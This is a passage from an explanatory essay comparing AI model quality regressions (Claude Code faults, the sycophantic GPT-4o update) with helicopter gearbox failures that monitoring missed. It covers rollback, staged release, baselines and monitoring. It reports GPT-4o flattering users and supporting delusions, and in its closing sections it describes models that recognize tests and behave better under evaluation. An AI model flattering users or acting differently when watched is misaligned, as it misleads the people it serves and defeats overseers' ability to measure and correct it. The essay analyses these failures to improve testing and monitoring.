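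The searches were more alike than the faults. In both years, overlapping changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, erratic decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that the symptoms depended on when people used Claude Code and which features they used. Each time, other changes also hid a fault. In 2026, two unrelated experiments made the deletion of reasoning hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public.

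The timing could also easily have misled users. Anthropic had already reversed the first two changes by April 14, when Nolan (2026) described the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash over reports of performance*. The company introduced the third change on April 16, and users who still saw poor answers could not have known that the cause was new.

The company wrote both post-mortems itself, and outsiders can't check the shares of requests or the internal test results. A provider's investigation can also miss a fault. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI had found several smaller problems and shifts in behavior, but no single large cause, for complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Fitch, a Codex user, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a fault released on October 1, 2025 outlasted that investigation. Fitch reported its cause the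 following January. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from those in the user's own environment and fall back to other behavior without an error message. Fitch adds that the fault appeared only in release builds, the versions that ordinary users install.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

After complaints about Claude 3 in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same model file from a frozen copy. A provider with such a copy can restore the original weights exactly. Unlike a new bearing, which might have a defect of its own, the restored model has already worked well in service.

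Clinton saw nowhere that drift could occur. But reloading the weights would not have fixed any of the six problems that Anthropic later reported, in 2025 and 2026. For an exact rollback, the provider has to keep the weights, system prompt, tools, serving software, compiler and settings, and still have the same type of chip. It can't restore an outside search engine that has since changed.

Rolling back an update can end a fault quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew one to GPT-4o in 2025, but it doesn't necessarily remove the cause. If Anthropic had only restored its December workaround, the compiler bug would have remained and could have caused errors again the next time someone removed the workaround. Anthropic instead replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

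A rollback also gives up whatever the change was meant to achieve, such as the shorter waits in Claude Code, and it doesn't correct code that users already accepted from a faulty version.

### When every copy has the same fault

Suppose a factory has 100 pumps, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. On average one pump fails each month, which the crew can handle. Suppose also that a provider runs 100 copies of a model, and each month there is a 1 percent chance of an update that breaks them all. The average is still one broken copy a month, but all 100 break together, about once every eight years.

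A spare therefore protects the factory much better than the provider. If two pumps each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail that month is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. Two copies of the same model that receive the same update fail together, so the chance that both fail is still 1 percent. A useful backup has to be a different model, such as the previous version or one from another company.

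Machines can share faults too, for example if a factory fits the same badly made bearing to every pump. But the bearings would probably still fail at different times, so the first failure could warn the crew about the others.

Variety among servers can limit the damage from a bad update. Anthropic ran Claude on three types of chip, and two of its 2025 faults did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. But engineers have to check every change on each type of chip. InfoQ reports that Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, a competitor, questioned whether the flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers' experience. A fault on only some servers also leads to contradictory complaints, which made Anthropic's faults hard to trace.

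### Staged release

A provider can keep a bad update from reaching everyone at once by releasing it to a small share of users first. Problems in that group are an early warning for the remaining users, much like the first vibration from a damaged bearing. The warning period ends when the provider extends the release to them.

Suppose a model handles 100,000 requests a day and fails on 10 percent of them, and an update raises that rate to 12 percent. If 1 percent of users receive the update, it handles about 1,000 requests a day. After two days, the increase in failures equals about three standard deviations, and the worse version has handled 2,000 requests. With a full release, it would have handled 200,000 in that time.

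Smaller faults take much longer to find. If the failure rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, a 1 percent release would take about 50 days to show it as clearly, and a 25 percent release about three. It therefore makes sense to enlarge the group in steps, looking for large faults first and smaller ones later.

The provider should choose at random which users get the update and compare them with users of the old version on the same days. If people start asking harder questions, both groups will do worse and the difference between them will still reflect the update. Each user should also stay in one group, because some faults appear only after a long session.

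Anthropic's small test groups did not prevent the 2025 faults. A staged release catches a fault only if the test group encounters the conditions that trigger it and the measurements can detect it. A one-hour trial could not have revealed the Claude Code error that affected sessions idle for more than an hour. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and soak periods, meaning extra time to watch for problems, for any change that might make the model less capable. It might not have counted the August 2025 load-balancing change among these, because that change was not supposed to affect the answers.

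### Recording a new baseline after repair

After a repair, the old baseline is still needed to check the machine before a new one replaces it. When a workshop rewinds an electric motor, replacing the wire in its coils, NASA has the engineer measure vibration at the same points as before. No reading should exceed the motor's reference reading by more than 10 percent, so a point that used to vibrate at 0.10 inches per second may now reach 0.11. The check is necessary because rewinding can damage other parts of the motor and doesn't correct iron that heat has already distorted.

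Retraining a model can also fix one behavior but damage another. Suppose the airline retrains its assistant because it answers only 70 percent of refund questions correctly. The new version gets 90 percent of those right, but its accuracy on baggage questions drops from 95 to 88 percent. If the airline then records a new baseline, 88 percent becomes normal and later tests won't flag the loss. The airline should compare every score with the old baseline and decide whether the decline is acceptable before replacing it.

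After an exact rollback, the old baseline still applies, and the airline can use it to confirm that the repair worked. It should also keep a copy of the faulty version for testing new evaluations. An evaluation that doesn't distinguish the faulty version from the good one would probably miss the same fault next time. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that were better at distinguishing working from broken software.

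Even a successful repair can slightly change a model's normal behavior. Anthropic warned that its exact method for finding likely tokens might include a few borderline tokens that the old method excluded, or the reverse, and that some customers might want to adjust their settings. The repair itself could therefore trigger an alarm for a customer who compares the model's text with answers from before August 2025.

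## Failures that monitoring missed

The searches for faults in Claude began because users complained. In 2016, a helicopter crashed near Turøy, on Norway's west coast, when its gearbox broke. Nobody had noticed a problem beforehand, even though the gearbox had two monitoring systems and technicians had inspected it on schedule. OpenAI's test results were also reassuring in April 2025, just before it released a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

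### The Turøy accident

On April 29, 2016, an Airbus EC 225 LP Super Puma helicopter was carrying 11 passengers from an oil platform in the North Sea to Bergen. It had been flying level at 2,000 feet for about a minute when its main rotor came off. The helicopter fell onto a small island, killing the passengers and both pilots. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) describes the flight as normal until the rotor came off. The recorded data include a warning of metal particles in the gearbox oil, but it came about two seconds after the gearbox had started to break up.

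The gearbox reduces the engines' 23,000 revolutions per minute to 265 at the rotor. In its last stage, eight planet gears roll around a central gear, inside a fixed ring, and turn the rotor shaft. The inside of each planet gear also serves as the outer race of a bearing, and rollers run along it. One planet gear split and jammed the others. The ring then burst and the rotor detached. No other part could take over the load once a planet gear had broken.

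### How the crack grew

The manufacturer hardens the gear's surface by adding carbon to the outer millimeter or so of steel. This compresses the surface, which makes it harder for a crack to grow straight inward. Investigators traced the fatal crack to a microscopic pit in the outer race. A stray particle had probably scratched a roller, which then damaged the race, but the investigators recovered no scratched roller to confirm this.

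Cracks like this usually run a short way beneath the surface, turn back up and release a flake of metal, a process called spalling. The damaged spot then sheds more flakes as the rollers pass over it. So a failing bearing normally releases plenty of metal before anything breaks, and the helicopter's designers relied on this.

The Turøy crack went deeper instead. Many of its branches turned toward the surface but stopped before reaching it, and Airbus Helicopters counted 34 of them in one short stretch. Only three areas flaked before the accident, totaling 28 square millimeters. The main crack passed below the hardened layer, turned toward the gear teeth and cut through the rim. The investigators still don't fully understand why it took this path.

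The investigators also don't know how long the crack took to grow. Airbus Helicopters had inspected the gearbox 260 flight hours earlier and reported no damage inside, so the crack probably started after that. The company used marks on the broken surfaces to estimate that the crack grew for at least 18 flight hours beneath the race and 55 through the rim, or about three weeks of flying in total. The investigators' metallurgists found too little evidence for any estimate. If Airbus is right, there was time to act, but the onboard sensors could detect almost nothing until the gear broke, so their P-F interval was still close to zero.

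### What the chip detectors could catch

A chip detector is a magnetic plug that collects steel particles from the oil. Three of the helicopter's detectors turned on a cockpit warning if particles bridged a gap of about 2.3 millimeters. Technicians also had to inspect these plugs every 50 flight hours. They would have removed the gearbox for a total of 50 square millimeters of metal, or for a single particle of 2 square millimeters. They inspected the plugs six times after installing the gearbox, the last time about 15 flight hours before the accident, and found nothing.

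The detectors missed the damage partly because the gear shed so little metal and partly because they catch few particles from this part of the gearbox, only 12 percent in a test. At that rate, a gear would have to shed about 420 square millimeters of metal for the detectors to collect 50, and the Turøy gear shed 28. Catching one large flake would have been enough, but if each of the three damaged areas had released one, the detectors would still have had about a 68 percent chance (0.88³) of missing all three. The actual number and size of the flakes are unknown.

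The oil cooler also trapped the largest particles before they could reach the filter, where a technician might have found them. Nobody knew this until investigators found particles in the wreck's cooler. The cooler had its own magnetic plug, but the plug triggered no warning, and technicians checked it only at oil changes, typically every 800 flight hours or two years.

European rules required chip detectors but set no minimum for how much debris they had to catch. In its failure analysis, the manufacturer rated a broken planet gear as extremely improbable and listed an in-flight warning without specifying what it would be.

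### Why the vibration system found nothing

The helicopter had 25 vibration sensors, eight of them on the main gearbox, but only one covered both sets of planet gears. Vibration analysis works well on a bearing in a fixed housing with a sensor close by, but a planet gear's bearing travels around the gearbox as it turns. Its weak, high-frequency vibration fades before it reaches a sensor on the casing, and the meshing gear teeth vibrate more strongly than a damaged bearing.

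Airbus Helicopters reviewed about 150 flight hours of recordings and found no abnormal trend. The gearbox had vibrated less than the fleet average, so comparing it with other gearboxes would have made it look unusually healthy.

Investigators already knew about this weakness and, after an earlier accident, had recommended research into better detection. A Cranfield University study concluded in 2015 that sensors inside the gearbox were feasible and could improve on external ones, but the internal sensors were not ready for service when the Turøy gear broke.

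### The 2009 accident

In that earlier accident, on April 1, 2009, an AS 332 L2 Super Puma with the same type of planet gears lost its rotor off Scotland, killing all 16 people on board. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) again found a fatigue fracture in a planet gear.

This time, according to AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011), technicians had found a warning sign, a metal particle on a chip detector, 36 flight hours before the accident. Because of a misunderstanding between the operator and the manufacturer, nobody opened the gearbox. FlightGlobal adds that the flight recorder recorded chips building up in the oil three minutes before the gear failed, but the crew's first indication of trouble was a sudden drop in oil pressure.

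A ring of magnets, meant to keep debris out of the lower gearbox, had made detection harder. Airbus estimated that the ring collected around 85 percent of the particles, which then couldn't reach the detector below. Airbus removed the magnets from the fleet, and operators began to inspect the detectors more often. When the AAIB recommended additional ways to detect damage, Airbus replied that the existing detectors were sufficient to ensure flight safety. The AAIB rated that answer inadequate but closed the recommendation.

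The evidence didn't quite fit this explanation. The recovered pieces of the gear had little surface damage, so any flaking must have been confined to the missing quarter, which could have settled the matter but was never found. In its report, the AAIB raised the possibility that a crack could grow inside a gear without releasing particles, although it suspected a flaw in the steel.

Airbus also began a test program, which other gearbox problems delayed for years. In the main test, a gear that had already lost 28 square millimeters of its surface ran for another 163 hours. The damage spread to 1,932 square millimeters, but the gear didn't break. Airbus presented the program's results to the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on April 29, 2016, and said that current maintenance procedures ensured safety. The Turøy gear broke a few hours later. It had lost 28 square millimeters of its surface,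 the same amount the test gear had lost before the test began.

The test was good evidence about gears that flake in the usual way. It could not show that every gear would do so.

### The gears nobody cut open

The scrapped gears may have held better evidence. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that fewer than 10 percent of these planet gears reached their intended operating time. Workshops rejected the rest early, mostly for dents, corrosion or pits, and recorded the reason for each rejection. But Airbus did not routinely examine the rejected gears to find out how far the damage had gone. Between the two accidents, as far as the investigators could establish, it cut open none of the gears scrapped during overhauls, so nobody knows whether any of them had hidden cracks.

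At least one gear removed before the Turøy crash had cracks beneath its surface. It was taken out of a helicopter in Angola after a chip warning in December 2015, four months before the crash, but Airbus did not cut it open and find the cracks until October 2016. An earlier examination might have raised doubts about the fleet in time, though people might not have acted on evidence from a single gear.

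Airbus eventually examined nearly 500 used gears and found dents or tiny pits in almost all of them, which suggested that debris in the gearboxes was a common problem.

Service records also showed that spalling was more common in gears with FAG bearings than in those with bearings from the other supplier, NTN-SNR. Between 2001 and 2016, FAG gears had 22 cases, including both accidents, in about 676,000 flight hours, or 3.3 per 100,000 hours. NTN-SNR gears had 7 in about 600,000 hours, or 1.2 per 100,000. Small differences in shape put more pressure on the outer race of the FAG bearings. The AAIB's investigators didn't know about this difference in 2009, and nobody fully recognized it until after Turøy.

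Crews try to replace critical parts before they fail (Resnikoff's conundrum), so rejected parts are among the few clues to how other parts might fail.

### What changed after Turøy

Norway and the UK grounded the helicopters within two weeks, and EASA followed in June. EASA lifted its ban in October 2016, but Norway and the UK kept theirs until July 2017. By then Airbus had withdrawn the FAG gears. Regulators also required a new magnetic plug that caught about 50 percent of particles, up from 12 percent, with inspections at least every 10 flight hours.

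For the EC 225 LP, the planet gears' time limit fell from 4,400 flight hours to 1,100. Replacing gears by age is crude, but it doesn't depend on detecting a crack. The Turøy gear broke after about 1,340 hours, so it would have been replaced in time under the new limit. The limit would not have been enough by itself, because four of the nine outer-race cases the investigators listed, all in FAG gears, occurred before 1,100 hours.

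Airbus estimated the remaining risk of a planet gear breaking without warning at 4.3 in a billion per flight hour. The investigators objected that the estimate relied partly on an older helicopter with a different gearbox. For the two newer models alone, the estimate was 28 in a billion, more than six times as high. They also warned that even the new plug might not give a warning if a gear shed too little metal.

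The Accident Investigation Board Norway issued 12 safety recommendations. It asked EASA to set performance requirements for chip detectors, support research into this kind of cracking, and ensure that manufacturers examine rejected critical parts. The most ambitious recommendation was a design rule that no failure inside a main gearbox should be catastrophic, because the board reasoned that an adequate warning system might be impossible to build. It also asked Airbus to improve the gearbox's design so that safety would not depend on someone finding and correctly interpreting a few square millimeters of metal.

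### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported delusions.

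The update had been through several checks:

| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of abilities such as math and coding, and of personality | Generally good | Nothing specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They focused mostly on malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval didn't show whether the answers were good for them |
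| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was slightly off | Nobody explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on a model, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. The company weighed their unease against the favorable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

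OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account says the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also used these ratings to judge its user trials, so the training could make the model more flattering and raise its trial score at the same time. A larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain. This measure may have counted the fault as an improvement, whereas the helicopter's detectors only failed to find one.

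OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. Testing the changes separately could not have ruled that out.

By Sunday, April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. The repair was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a great many conversations took place in even a few days.

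Afterward, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, try some updates first with volunteers, and announce even subtle changes. It also planned to change how it used feedback to favor long-term satisfaction. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence that the new process works.

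### What a quiet monitor can rule out

The absence of an alarm is evidence only against failures the monitor can detect. Suppose that in a large fleet, 100 gearboxes have a crack that flakes in the usual way, and another 100 have a crack that sheds little metal. Chip detectors find 90 percent of the first kind and 10 percent of the second, leaving 10 and 90 undetected. A clean reading therefore makes the first fault about ten times less likely, but the second only about 10 percent less likely.

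A monitor's past record can hide this weakness. The investigators listed seven cases of outer-race damage before Turøy that did not end in an accident. Chip detectors revealed six of them, and an overhaul revealed the seventh. A crack that sheds little metal would appear on that list only if somebody happened to open the gearbox.

OpenAI could likewise have doubled its math and coding tests without learning any more about whether its model flattered users. Developers and engineers would benefit from listing the failures that matter, with the monitor that would catch each one and how they know it would. Where no monitor would catch a failure, they need a new test, a time limit or a safer design.

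The two cases also differ in that the crack grew gradually out of sight, while GPT-4o's behavior changed suddenly in front of its users. The helicopter had no sensor that could have found the crack, and such a sensor may not have been possible. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before the release, but its process didn't include such a test. After users noticed the problem, OpenAI could still restore the old version, whereas the helicopter could not recover once it lost its rotor.

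The 2009 accident is a closer match to OpenAI's case in one respect, because people had noticed a small sign beforehand. But a misunderstanding kept the gearbox closed, whereas OpenAI considered its testers' doubts and went ahead.

GPT-4o's flattery was also unusually blatant. Milder flattery that users enjoyed and never reported would have been more like the crack, and could have lasted much longer.

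### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently as a result, whereas a gear cracks the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The closest parallel in machinery is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, which polluted less during official emissions tests because engineers had written software to recognize those tests. During training, a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

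Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. That year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized many tests of its behavior as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such recognition as increasingly common. It is less clear how much this recognition distorts test results in general.

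If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of harm could be far too low. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 2 percent of sensitive conversations but never does so when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80 percent of tests. The measured rate would be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 percent. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4 percent.

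This is especially misleading when tracking a model over time. If the next version recognizes 95 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1 percent and the model appears four times safer, even though users get harmful advice as often as before.

### What monitoring of real use adds

An operator can avoid much of this problem by checking a random sample of real conversations, provided the model can't tell which ones are in the sample. If the model behaves well because any conversation might be checked, users still get the good behavior.

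Real use also provides enough cases to find rare failures. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1 percent chance of including an example, while a sample of 300,000 has about a 95 percent chance. People can't read that many, so the operator needs software to flag suspicious conversations. If the software wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, reviewers will have to sort through about 100 false alarms for every real case.

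Real conversations can also reveal missing tests. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Tests designed around earlier uses could easily have omitted this one.

Answers that users disliked most closely resemble rejected gears. A thumbs-down, like a workshop's note that a gear had dents, records that something was wrong but not how serious it was. Reading a random selection of these answers in full, where privacy rules allow, could reveal faults that nobody has thought to measure. Reviewers should also read some popular answers, since users may have liked answers that flattered them.

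Monitoring real use can find a failure only after it has reached someone, so it can't replace tests before release, but it can show whether those tests are still reliable. If reviewers find harmful advice in 2 percent of sensitive conversations and pre-release tests found it in only 0.4 percent, the operator should act on the higher figure and investigate the gap. The model may behave better when it recognizes a test, or the test questions may no longer resemble what users ask.
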